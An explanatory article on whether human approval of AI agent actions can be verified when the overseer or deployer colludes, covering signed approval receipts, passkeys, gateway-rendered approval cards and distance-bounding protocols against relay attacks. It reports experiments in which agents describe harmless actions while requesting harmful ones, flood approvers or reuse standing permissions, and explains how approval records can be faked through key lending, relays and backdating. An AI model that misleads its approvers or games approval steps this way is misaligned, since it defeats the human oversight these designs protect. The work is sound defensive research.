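# Can Human Oversight of AI Agents Be Verified When the Overseer May Collude?

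## What would have to be proved, and who might be lying?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a purchasing agent can read an invoice, match it against an order and instruct a bank to pay. Some of these steps can do serious damage if they go wrong and are hard to undo, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes from this that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it is running.

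In practice this usually means an approval step, where the agent proposes an action, stops, and continues only if a person reviews the proposal and agrees. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same logic across the major agent platforms, with the agent meant to resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

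The recording matters because people who were not present may later rely on it, and because some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight. The overseer is the named person who is supposed to review and approve the agent's action. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and usually employs the overseer. The verifier is anyone who wants proof that the review took place, such as a regulator, a bank or a treaty partner.

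Dana, a hypothetical finance officer, works for a company whose purchasing agent pays small invoices by itself but must stop for her approval on large ones. The agent proposes to pay a supplier €40,000. Dana's phone buzzes, and a minute later the payment goes out. Months later, a regulator wants to know whether Dana really reviewed that payment, and it has only the record. In this example, Dana is the overseer, her company is the deployer, and the regulator is the verifier.

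Such a record can be detailed. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, records the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the version of the plan under approval. Dana's record might show her name and job title, 14:32, "approved", and a link to the invoice. But the company's own software wrote all of these entries. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent and pauses it) and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify. The runtimes store the approval as an unsigned flag, which the regulator has to take on trust.

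*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that a declaration of oversight does not prove that oversight happened. In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) counts eleven documents on agent records and related schemes that reserve a place for the human's authorisation without defining what belongs there. He proposes that a field merely asserting human approval must not count as evidence of that approval.

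### Five claims inside one sentence

"Dana reviewed the payment" sounds like one fact. A verifier who wants proof has to take it apart into five claims:

1. The key was used.
2. The named person was present.
3. The true action was shown.
4. The person examined it.
5. The verdict was the person's own.

Dana's approvals are signed with a key, a secret number stored in her phone. A valid approval shows that somebody or something with access to the key produced it. Dana may have been on a train at 14:32 while a colleague held her phone. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for signed approvals that a regulator could check without the company's help. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards. According to the draft, a receipt ties an approval to an enrolled key, but the link from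 that key to a living person depends on whoever keeps the directory of approvers. The phone can add a flag meaning that it checked its user locally, but the check may be a PIN that the colleague knows.

Suppose instead that Dana was there, with her finger on the sensor. The screen may still have shown the right supplier's name while the payment instruction held somebody else's account number. *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, is meant to provide evidence that a verified user was present and approved one specific action, but it does not establish what a compromised display showed her.

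Even if the screen shows the correct amount (€40,000), supplier and account, Dana might tap "approve" between two meetings without reading it. Payments are also fairly easy to display, since a few numbers describe them completely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it displayed a command but not what the command would do. Someone who approves running a script approves whatever code it contains. Whether such a prompt "showed the true action" depends on how much of the action one thinks must be visible.

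Finally, Dana may read everything and still not make the decision herself. She notices that the supplier is new, and she has doubts, but she approves the invoice because her manager has told her to approve whatever comes from that supplier. Or she pastes the invoice into a chatbot and enters the answer it returns. In both cases, she opened the document and spent four minutes on it, which leaves all the traces of an examination, even though her manager or the chatbot made the decision.

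The list's order is for convenience and does not mean that one claim implies another. Dana could study a printout of the payment carefully, decide, and phone a colleague to press the button on her device. She would have examined the payment and reached a verdict, but the claim that she was present at the device would be false. A verifier therefore needs separate evidence for each claim.

The five claims also don't cover everything one might want from oversight, since all five can be true when the reviewer's decision is wrong or has no effect. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects, and a redesigned interface made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports four public workflows, built with the automation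 tool n8n, that went ahead with the protected action after the reviewer had pressed "Reject". Both failures are serious, but neither involves a false record of review.

### Three ways to cheat

Credential lending means letting someone or something else use one's key, device or identity. Dana gives an assistant her phone and PIN, or lets the purchasing agent reach her key directly. The claim that her key was used is still true, but the claim that she was present is false, and normally so are the claims that follow, because nobody showed Dana anything. Stronger login technology does not remove the problem. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard for logging in, concedes that a determined user can share any authenticator and notes that some products now include a feature for sharing keys with other people.

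Lending is different from open delegation because Dana's regulator believes that it is looking at Dana, whereas a service that accepts an openly delegated agent knows that it is accepting an agent. World, the company that scans irises to establish that an account belongs to a real human, sells open delegation. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes its toolkit, which lets verified people delegate their identity to agents.

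In a relay, someone passes the verifier's challenges to another party and returns that party's answers. Unlike lending, a relay leaves the secret with its holder. Suppose the company installs an approval terminal that requires a reply from Dana's staff card. An accomplice at the terminal forwards each message to the card, which is in Dana's pocket across town, and sends back the card's replies. The key is used even though Dana is not there. A relay can also run the other way. Dana sits at the terminal, and when the verifier asks her what the invoice is for, she forwards the question to a language model and repeats its answer. She is present but has not examined the invoice.

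Rubber-stamping is approving without examining. If Dana rubber-stamps a payment, the claims about the key, the person and the screen are true, but the claim that she examined the payment is false. The claim that the verdict was her own is less clear-cut, because she chose to press the button but formed no view of the payment. It seems more sensible to count that claim as false too.

| | Key used | Person present | True action shown to her | She examined it | Verdict her own |
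|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lending | true | false | false | false | false |
| Relay to Dana's distant card | true | false | false | false | false |
| Relay of questions to a helper | true | true | true | false | false |
| Rubber-stamping | true | true | true | false | false |

The table gives the ordinary case of each, but it doesn't show a difference that matters for detection. Rubber-stamping leaves no sign that Dana understood the invoice, whereas if Dana relays questions to a helper, all of them get good answers.

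### Careless or colluding, and with whom

Most writing on approval steps focuses on tired reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who keeps clicking at the three-hundredth routine approval and lets the one malicious action through, while a reviewer with only five requests reads each of them. The first reviewer is careless but wants to do the job, and fewer requests and clearer screens can help her.

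An overseer colludes by knowingly helping to produce a false record of review. Dana may leave the same record of the €40,000 payment whether she is careless or colluding, but she will respond quite differently to a remedy. If she is colluding, she will supply a PIN, a fingerprint or her face when asked, and she will find the answer if she is asked a question.

Whether Dana is colluding depends on what she knows about the record. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent's actions through without prompts. Those users knew they were reviewing nothing, but they presumably answered to nobody else and deceived no one. Dana is colluding if she switches on the same setting knowing that her company will file each payment as "reviewed by finance officer".

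It matters a great deal who Dana colludes with. If a supplier pads its invoice and splits the surplus with her, the company is the victim and has good reason to help the regulator. It can hand over logs, add a second reviewer, or slip a faulty invoice into her queue. Collusion with the agent requires no intentions on the agent's part and may not involve a bribe. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person approving an agent's actions is often also the person using it to get work done, so Dana may lend the agent her key just to stop the interruptions.

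When the deployer orders the collusion, most of that help disappears, because the company writes the display software, keeps the log, and decides which key belongs to which name. Schrock warns that an operator who alone controls the directory of approvers could enrol its own key under a legitimate approver's name, and would then not even need Dana. The defence that Kodathala and colleagues built relies on the machine that draws the approval screen and executes the payment. That is reasonable when the attacker is a hijacked agent, but here Dana's employer would presumably own the machine.

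### The cryptography this needs

A secret key is a long random number that only its holder is supposed to know, such as the 256-bit number inside Dana's phone. The phone uses its secret key sk to compute a digital signature σ = Sign(sk, m) on a message m. Anyone can check the signature by running Verify(pk, m, σ) with the matching public key pk. If the phone signs "pay €40,000 to account 7731" and someone changes the account to 7732, the check fails. The regulator can run the check without being able to sign anything. If the phone and the company shared one secret instead, either could have produced the proof, so it would not show which of them did.

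A signature alone does not show when it was made. In a challenge-and-response exchange, the verifier sends a fresh value, such as 4821, and the party being checked, called the prover, must combine it with the secret and return the result. If the verifier sent 4821 again, a saved copy of the first response would pass, so the value should be a nonce, which never repeats under the same key. A nonce does not have to be unpredictable, as Temoshok and colleagues note, so a counter (1, 2, 3) is enough for some purposes. The challenge must also be random if a cheat could benefit from preparing the response in advance.

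A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key k and an input x and returns bits that look random to anyone without k. Dana's staff card and the terminal might share k. Both can then compute F(k, 17) and get the same string, but an eavesdropper who has collected the outputs for inputs 1 to 16 can do no better than guess it.

Exclusive-or, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applied bit by bit, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, and applying 0110 again restores the original: 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. If 0110 was random and secret, someone who sees only 1101 learns nothing about 1011. This makes it easy to split a secret into two strings that are useless on their own.

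The last item is hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter, and can prove which code it runs. Dana's company might run the program that draws the approval screen inside one. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and the regulator checks whether that program is the version it inspected. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for approving high-risk agent actions, reserves its highest assurance level for keys held in this kind of hardware.

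### What would count as a proof

A proof system has to meet two requirements. Completeness means that if Dana did the review properly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − α, for some small α. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most β, for some small β, whatever the cheats do within a stated set of abilities. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a regulator can achieve perfect completeness by accepting every record or perfect soundness by rejecting every record. A rule that discards any approval made in under thirty seconds does badly on both. It would reject a quick approval of an invoice Dana had already checked that morning, and accept a slow approval when Dana had just left the screen open and looked out of the window.

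Soundness is always relative to a particular claim. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish the claim that Dana's device signed a given action from the stronger claim that she saw it, which holds only if the page displayed the action accurately.

A guarantee also covers only particular kinds of cheating, and most existing work does not cover a colluding overseer. The same team's security definition covers every efficient attacker who controls the agent, together with a user who is "honest but may be inattentive". It excludes a person who knowingly approves a harmful action, as does Ganesan. Temoshok and colleagues state that their protections guard against theft of credentials but not against wilful disclosure, for which they see "very few technical controls". These exclusions are sensible when the aim is to stop thieves and hijacked agents. But a guarantee that assumes Dana is honest no longer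 applies if she joins the attackers, because they then have the secrets and the body it relies on.

Schrock accepts a weaker goal. His receipts leave a signed record with a name on it, so if the €40,000 turns out to be stolen, the regulator knows whom to question first. They do not prevent approvers from colluding or being coerced.

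## What does a signed approval prove?

Schrock's receipts would give the regulator a signature with Dana's name on it. How much that signature proves depends on what exactly her phone signed and on who wrote the text she was looking at. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), that tries to get both right. They call it deliberately conventional, because Microsoft and others had already published most of its parts, so it is a fair example of good practice in late 2026. Dana's payment would go through it in seven steps:

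1. The agent asks to pay €40,000 to a supplier's account and may add an explanation in its own words. The request goes to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot control and that makes the actual payments.
2. The gateway turns the request into an effect descriptor Δ, a structured record of the tool, the amount, the account and every other argument. The agent's explanation is not part of it. The gateway writes Δ in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and each number in a fixed notation, so that the same content always produces the same text.
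3. The gateway computes the digest h = H(Δ). H is a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string (here 256 bits) in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If one digit of the account number changes, h changes too.
4. The company's policy requires approval for large payments, so the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number, id.
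5. Dana opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway has built this page, the "card", from Δ. The card lists every recipient in its title and flags an account that the company has never paid before. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it sits in a box marked as untrusted.
6. Dana approves, and her phone signs a challenge. In slightly simplified form, the challenge is c = H(h, id, n), where n is a nonce.
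7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt. When the agent comes back with id, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored Δ. If the agent now asks for a different payment, the gateway refuses.

Effect binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action that will be executed. Steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 achieve it here. European payment rules from 2018 require a narrower version for online payments, in which the authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee, while ASU covers every argument of a request.

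Binding would be of little use without step 5. If the agent wrote the card, Dana's signature might be bound to a payment she had misunderstood.

### What a passkey attests

Dana's phone signs with a passkey, a key pair created for one particular website or service. Passkeys follow W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, a standard from the consortium that maintains the technical rules of the web. The part of the phone that holds the secret key, the authenticator, computes

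σ = Sign(sk, A ∥ H(C)),

where ∥ means placing one string after another. C contains the challenge c and the web address of the page that requested the signature. A contains data from the authenticator itself, including two flags about the user.

The "user present" flag means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it, and anyone's touch is enough. The "user verified" flag records the local check mentioned earlier, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. This is better evidence that Dana was there, but W3C cautions that it doesn't give the service a concrete identification of the user. Two verified signatures from one passkey indicate the same "user", but that may be more than one person, since people can share a device's PIN or each enrol a fingerprint on it.

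The flags are also only as trustworthy as the authenticator that sets them, and W3C allows authenticators made entirely of software. Kodathala and colleagues used one in place of the phone in their experiments. The gateway accepted its signatures, even though they had configured the gateway to require user verification and no person had touched anything. A regulator can guard against this by requiring attestation, a cryptographic proof of what kind of authenticator produced the key. It can also require a passkey that cannot be copied. Many passkeys synchronise between devices, but whether a passkey may do so is fixed when it is created, and A records this. With both precautions, the regulator knows that the signature came from one particular piece of hardware, but not who was holding it.

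W3C defines user consent as agreeing to what is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. But the authenticator registers only a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, and it signs the challenge without displaying it. The challenge, c, is a 256-bit value that doesn't reveal the €40,000 it stands for, so Dana has to rely on the approval page for the amount.

### Seven properties, and ten runtimes without them

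Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval step should have:

- P1, agent independence: nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, answer, alter or replay the approval.
- P2, effect binding: the action that runs has the digest that the overseer's device signed.
- P3, freshness and single use: an approval expires, and it causes at most one execution.
- P4, trusted rendering: trusted code computes the whole card from Δ, apart from the marked box for the agent's explanation, and different actions never produce the same card.
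- P5, non-repudiation: anyone with the overseer's public key can check that her device signed this digest.
- P6, scope integrity: a standing permission ("allow similar payments") covers only what the overseer approved, apart from fields that it explicitly leaves open within a limit.
- P7, flood resistance: the agent cannot obtain approval by sheer number of requests.

Their audit of ten agent runtimes measured several of these properties by running test programs against nine runtimes and reading the code of the tenth. They could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three had it and one had it in part. In the other four, after the person approved an action, another party or program could change what would run. In five mechanisms, an approval worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier state. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited it.

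The finding that no runtime produces a record a third party can verify comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, not from an experiment. The audit also covers only each runtime's default behavior, and a careful company can add a good deal to those defaults.

### What the proofs assume about Dana

To find out whether ASU really has such properties, Kodathala and colleagues modelled it in Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exists, however many times the protocol runs. In the model, the agent chooses every request, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message, but it cannot break the cryptography. They tested 53 statements about ASU and some weaker designs, and each came out true or false as they had predicted. The main results rest on three hypotheses:

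- H1: the human decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- H2: only the person who holds the device can enrol that person's first key.
- H3: the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge it passes to the authenticator.

Dropping H1, H2 or H3 makes an attack possible again, but proving that an approval works only once requires none of them. Proving that Dana's authenticator signed this exact digest requires only H2, and proving that Dana herself approved the payment requires all three.

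Non-repudiation means that a signer cannot credibly deny a signature later, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version concerns the device. A judge who has only Dana's public key will accept a receipt for (h, id) only if her authenticator signed exactly that pair, even if the approval page was dishonest. The weaker version was the only main property that failed when the team replaced the passkey with a secret shared by the phone and the gateway. The stronger version concerns Dana's consent, and it fails if the page is dishonest or she bases her decision on something other than the card.

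The team's security definition assumes an honest user. It counts an approval step as secure if there is only a negligible chance that an action runs without an honest user having approved it. If Dana knowingly approves a fraudulent invoice, that doesn't violate the definition. The regulator's problem extends to genuine invoices too, because the record is false if Dana never looked at the invoice.

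### What the experiments measured

No people took part in the experiments. Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers with assumed error rates, and also 15 current language models, which some companies already use to approve agents' actions.

In one experiment, the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. Across 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver read a card written by the agent. When the gateway wrote the card, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, always through actions that the policy allowed without approval. The approver was simulated and checked every detail of the card against the task, which the team treats as an upper bound on what a person could do. With a different simulated approver, who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the attack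 succeeded 54% of the time with or without the gateway's card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

The language models also did better, catching 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. But they refused 16% of the harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

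Even with ASU's limits switched on, an agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests still got one approved 45% to 60% of the time when the approver sometimes overlooked things. Standing permissions made careless approval riskier. In tests where an agent tried to reuse a permission, its success rate against a careless approver rose from 30% to 70% when ASU offered an "allow similar" option, because one approval also covered later requests.

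The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer did just as well in almost every test, unsurprisingly, since no test tampered with that computer's display. The phone is still useful to the regulator because its key lets outsiders verify the receipt.

These results are good evidence that an approver who reads the card will be much harder to deceive. We can learn little from them about Dana if she is colluding, because in the simulation's terms she approves with probability 1, however clear the card is.

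### What other designs assume

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to web browsers in which an agent clicks and fills in forms for the user. The software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, and ignores the label on the button. It shows these details on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page cannot alter them, with "Deny" as the default. When the form is sent, the software compares the outgoing recipient and amount with what the user approved. Across 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks), attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no confirmation step, in 72% with a conventional confirmation based on the page's label, and in none with the card.

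The human was again simulated, and was programmed to refuse everything the card flagged as high-risk. The zero shows that the attacks were flagged or blocked, not that people would heed the flag. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with real users. Their user also has no reason to fake an approval, because the user's own money is at stake and the browser runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control. The design doesn't produce a signature for anyone else to check, so if Dana's company used it, the regulator would receive only a log entry containing the word "approved".

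Payment standards do aim to provide evidence to outsiders. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (AP2), which Google started, is based on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A component called the Trusted Surface shows the purchase to the user and obtains the signature. This component must not use a language model, and the protocol describes it as "trusted to get informed user consent". If a dispute arises, the parties can check the signatures and use the mandates as evidence of what the user saw.

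The cryptography does not prove that last step. A valid mandate shows that a key signed a purchase, but the rest holds only if the Trusted Surface worked correctly and the user was actually looking. AP2 also lets a single organisation play several or all of the protocol's roles, so Dana's employer could run the Trusted Surface itself. Nor does the user need to see each purchase. In the "human not present" mode, Dana would sign a set of limits in advance, for example one supplier and at most €50,000, and the agent would sign the €40,000 payment with its own key. This arrangement is honest, but the resulting record contains no claim that Dana reviewed the payment.

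The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards for agents, drawing on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a related format from Mastercard. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, presents Verifiable Intent as evidence of "what the user actually approved". It links the user to a key, often through the login check on a device, so it has the same limits as that check. The alliance's specifications are still in development. The goals in its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* include instructions that a service can verify and agents that never hold their users' credentials. Both would help a user who wants to keep her credentials to herself, but a colluding overseer wants to hand them over.

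Identity standards for companies rely more on a central server. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for internet standards, requires a grant from an authorisation server, which decides who may access what. A click in the agent's own window is not sufficient. For human approval, the draft points to CIBA, an OpenID Foundation standard in which the server sends a request to the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues note that CIBA produces a token that lets the agent proceed, but not a user's signature over the details. The regulator would have to trust the server's report that Dana tapped "approve".

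The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident logs. The minimum entries include the agent, the person or system it acts for, the action, the decision and the time, but not what the approver saw. An internet standards working group has since adopted the draft and could still add that entry.

Microsoft's approval design comes closest to addressing the fifth claim, that the verdict was the person's own. According to Kodathala and colleagues, its software does not count a language model's output as a human approval. This works when the output is labelled as a model's. But if Dana reads the model's answer on another screen and then presses the button, the software treats the approval as an ordinary human one.

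### Which claims survive collusion

If Dana colludes, a valid ASU receipt still proves the claim that her key was used, and it proves exactly which payment the key signed for. Of the other four claims, only the one about the display keeps any support, and only while the company is honest:

| Claim | Dana honest | Dana colludes, company honest | Dana and company collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key was used | proved | proved | proved only for a key registered in her name |
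| The named person was present | supported by the PIN or fingerprint check | not shown | not shown |
| The true action was shown | proved, if the gateway is sound | shown to whoever held the phone | not shown |
| The person examined it | assumed | not shown | not shown |
| The verdict was the person's own | assumed | not shown | not shown |

Suppose Dana takes a share of the supplier's padded invoice without the company's knowledge. Only H1 fails. H2 and H3 still hold because the company enrolled her key properly and its gateway displays the right card. The regulator can still rely on the results that don't need H1. It knows that her authenticator signed for this payment, that the approval worked only once, and that the gateway sent the correct card to the phone, though a colleague with her PIN may have received it.

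If the company colludes, H2 and H3 no longer hold either. The company can enroll its own key under Dana's name, as Schrock warned, or show her a blank page and collect her signature. It can also backdate an approval, because the gateway supplies both the times in Δ and the nonce, so Dana could sign in November for a payment made in March. Nobody can rewrite ASU's log without a certain key, but the company running the gateway would presumably have that key.

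Outsiders can fix much of this. A body independent of the company could check Dana's identity when she registers her passkey. The regulator can ask for Δ, compute H(Δ) itself, check the signature, and compare the amount and account in Δ with the bank's records, so the company cannot pass off a signature for €40,000 as approval of a €45,000 payment. The company could also file each receipt with an outsider on the day of the payment, which would rule out backdating by months.

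The bank could fix this more thoroughly by taking over the gateway's work. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, describes a new draft that could make this easier. CIBA suits approvals that the agent's side requests before the agent begins, but it works poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task. In the new draft, the protected service issues a signed challenge for a single operation, and an authorisation server must obtain approval before the operation can proceed. If the bank ran both the service and the server, it would choose the challenge and control what the approval page says, so the company could no longer misstate the payment or backdate the signature.

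The bank would then know that Dana's authenticator had answered a fresh challenge about this exact payment, but not whether the phone was in her hand, on a colleague's desk, or somewhere else and connected through a relay.

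## How does distance bounding detect a relayed check?

A distance-bounding protocol uses timing to check whether a device is nearby. Suppose Dana's company installs the approval terminal from the earlier example, which releases a large payment only after a reply from her staff card. The terminal is in the finance office, and the card should be there too. The terminal sends the card challenges, times the answers, and calculates an upper limit on how far away the card is.

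The relay problem is older than contactless cards. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces it to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A beginner plays two chess grandmasters by post, as white against one and black against the other. She sends each grandmaster's moves to the other, so they are really playing each other. She therefore wins one game or draws both, without needing to know the rules.

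Neither grandmaster can expose her by studying the moves, because a grandmaster did choose every one of them. In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed that identity checks have the same weakness, using the Fiat–Shamir protocol, in which a prover shows that it knows a secret without revealing it. While a customer is paying in a store, the store's owner can pass along challenges from a terminal somewhere else and send back the customer's answers, without learning the customer's secret. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) recounts that Adi Shamir, one of the protocol's inventors, had said it would stay secure even after a million runs in a Mafia-owned store. A relay attack in which the distant prover is honest and doesn't know about the relay is therefore called mafia fraud.

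In Dana's case, one thief holds a fake card against the terminal while another stands beside Dana on the train with a card reader in a bag. A longer key or a better signature scheme wouldn't stop them, because the response comes from Dana's real card. Encryption wouldn't either, because the thieves can forward a message they can't read.

According to the survey by Avoine and colleagues, Hancke relayed an access card over a radio link with a range of 50 metres, and Drimer and Murdoch used a relay to attack the British "Chip and PIN" payment system. In the second attack, a customer puts a card into a rigged terminal that shows a small amount, and types the PIN. An accomplice in another shop then buys something expensive with the relayed card and the same PIN. The customer is charged for that purchase, even though the system uses strong cryptography and requires both a card and a PIN.

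### Measuring distance with a clock

A relay doesn't change the content of the messages, so a defence has to rely on something physical. Desmedt first suggested that the prover sign its GPS position, and later worked with Beth to propose timed exchanges. Signal strength is unreliable because an attacker can transmit with more power and appear closer. Timing an ultrasound signal also fails, because the attacker can carry the message by radio, which is about a million times faster than sound. The verifier therefore has to time a radio or light signal. No relay can carry a signal faster than the speed of light, c, which is about 0.3 metres per nanosecond.

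Let t_p be the time a signal needs to travel from the terminal to the card, and t_d the time the card needs to process the challenge. The terminal measures the whole round trip, t_m:

t_m = 2t_p + t_d

Solving for t_p and multiplying by c gives the distance:

d = c(t_m − t_d)/2

If the terminal measures a round trip of 120 nanoseconds and the card needs 100 of them for processing, the signal spent 20 nanoseconds in the air, so the card is 3 metres away. An error of 1 nanosecond in the round trip changes the calculated distance by about 15 centimetres, because the signal covers that distance twice. A relay to a card 5 kilometres away would add at least 33,000 nanoseconds, however good the equipment.

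Only the terminal needs an accurate clock. If the card reported when a challenge arrived, as in some one-way schemes, a dishonest card could report a false time. When the terminal times the round trip, a dishonest card can delay its answer and appear farther away than it is, but it can't make the signal travel faster. So d is an upper limit on the card's distance if the terminal has the right value for t_d.

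The card's processing time is a weak point. Avoine and colleagues consider a card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a signature. A variation of only 0.1% in this time is 0.1 milliseconds, which corresponds to 15 kilometres. An attacker may also be able to speed up the card. Many contactless cards take their clock signal from the reader, so an attacker's reader could run the clock faster, get the answer early and use the saved time to relay it over a longer distance. The remedy is to do all the slow cryptography before or after the timed part. During the timed part, the card should do almost no computation and always take the same time to respond.

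Each timed challenge is a single bit, and so is each answer. With a 100-bit challenge, an honest card would wait for the last bit before replying, but a cheat could start preparing the answer as soon as the first bits arrived. Extra bits for detecting transmission errors create the same opportunity. The answer must also depend on the challenge, or a dishonest prover could send it early, and on a secret, or someone beside the terminal could answer without the card.

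A single bit is easy to guess, so the terminal repeats the exchange n times.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Brands and Chaum published the first protocol of this kind in 1993. Here is their main version, with four rounds:

1. The card picks secret random bits M, say 1001. It sends the terminal a commitment, a value that fixes M without revealing it. (A hash of M together with a long random number would do.)
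2. The terminal picks random challenge bits C, say 0100, and keeps them to itself for now.
3. In round i, the terminal sends Cᵢ and starts its clock. The card immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, and the terminal stops the clock. Over the four rounds, the card returns 0100 ⊕ 1001 = 1101.
4. The card opens the commitment, which reveals M, and signs all the challenges it received and all the answers it gave.
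5. The terminal checks the commitment, the answers, the signature and the four times.

If the thieves forward each challenge to Dana's card and wait for the answer, they are too slow. But they can send the card guessed challenges in advance, say 0001. The card returns 0001 ⊕ 1001 = 1000. From these two values, the thieves can compute 0001 ⊕ 1000 = 1001, which is M. They can now answer every real challenge correctly and on time.

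The thieves fail at step 4 because Dana's card signs the challenges it received, 0001, which don't match the 0100 that the terminal sent. They can't change the signed message, so they succeed only if they guessed every challenge correctly. Each guess is right with probability 1/2, so n independent guesses are all right with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

They could also reverse the order, answering the terminal at random and passing the real challenges to the card afterwards. The signed challenges would then be right, but each signed answer would match the random one with probability only 1/2, so the chance of passing all n rounds is again (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 16 for four rounds and less than one in a million for twenty.

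### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

The final signature makes this protocol expensive for a cheap card. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, found a way to do without both the signature and the commitment. Theirs became the model for many later designs, and *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) still treats it as one of the canonical ones. The card and the terminal share a secret key K and a pseudorandom function F:

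1. The terminal sends a nonce, and the card sends one back.
2. Both compute F from K and the two nonces. They take 2n bits of the output and split them into two rows, R⁰ and R¹.
3. In round i, the terminal sends a random bit Cᵢ and starts its clock. If Cᵢ is 0, the card returns bit i of row R⁰. If Cᵢ is 1, it returns bit i of row R¹. It deletes the bit it did not send.
4. The terminal has computed the same rows, so it can check each answer as well as each time.

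During the timed part, the card only looks up one of two stored bits, which a simple circuit can do without waiting for a clock signal. The table below shows the first four rounds of bits from the diagram of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The last three rows add a relay that sends the card the guesses 0001 in advance and passes on the card's replies.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
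| Row R⁰ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row R¹ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terminal's challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relay's guessed challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit the relay obtains | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | accepted | rejected | accepted | accepted |

The relay guessed the challenge correctly in rounds 1 and 3, so it has the correct answers. It guessed wrong in round 2, and the card has already deleted the bit the terminal asks for. It also guessed wrong in round 4, but both rows happen to contain a 1 there, so its answer is still correct.

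In general, the relay's guess is right with probability 1/2, and it then answers correctly for certain. If the guess is wrong, its answer is still correct half the time. Its chance of answering correctly is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 per round, or (3/4)ⁿ for n rounds. Four rounds stop the relay only about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to about one in a million takes 48 rounds, compared with 20 in Brands and Chaum's protocol.

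The card's own nonce prevents a worse attack. Without it, the thieves could run the card twice on the same terminal nonce, first with one set of challenges and then with the opposite set, and collect both rows. Because the card's nonce never repeats, the second run produces different rows. Hancke and Kuhn also allow a version without this nonce, for cards that can detect when someone is running them at twice normal speed.

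Radio noise complicates all of this, because it corrupts some answers from honest cards. Hancke and Kuhn therefore let a card pass if at least k of its n answers are correct. A relay that guesses passes with probability

Σ (n choose i) · (3/4)ⁱ · (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

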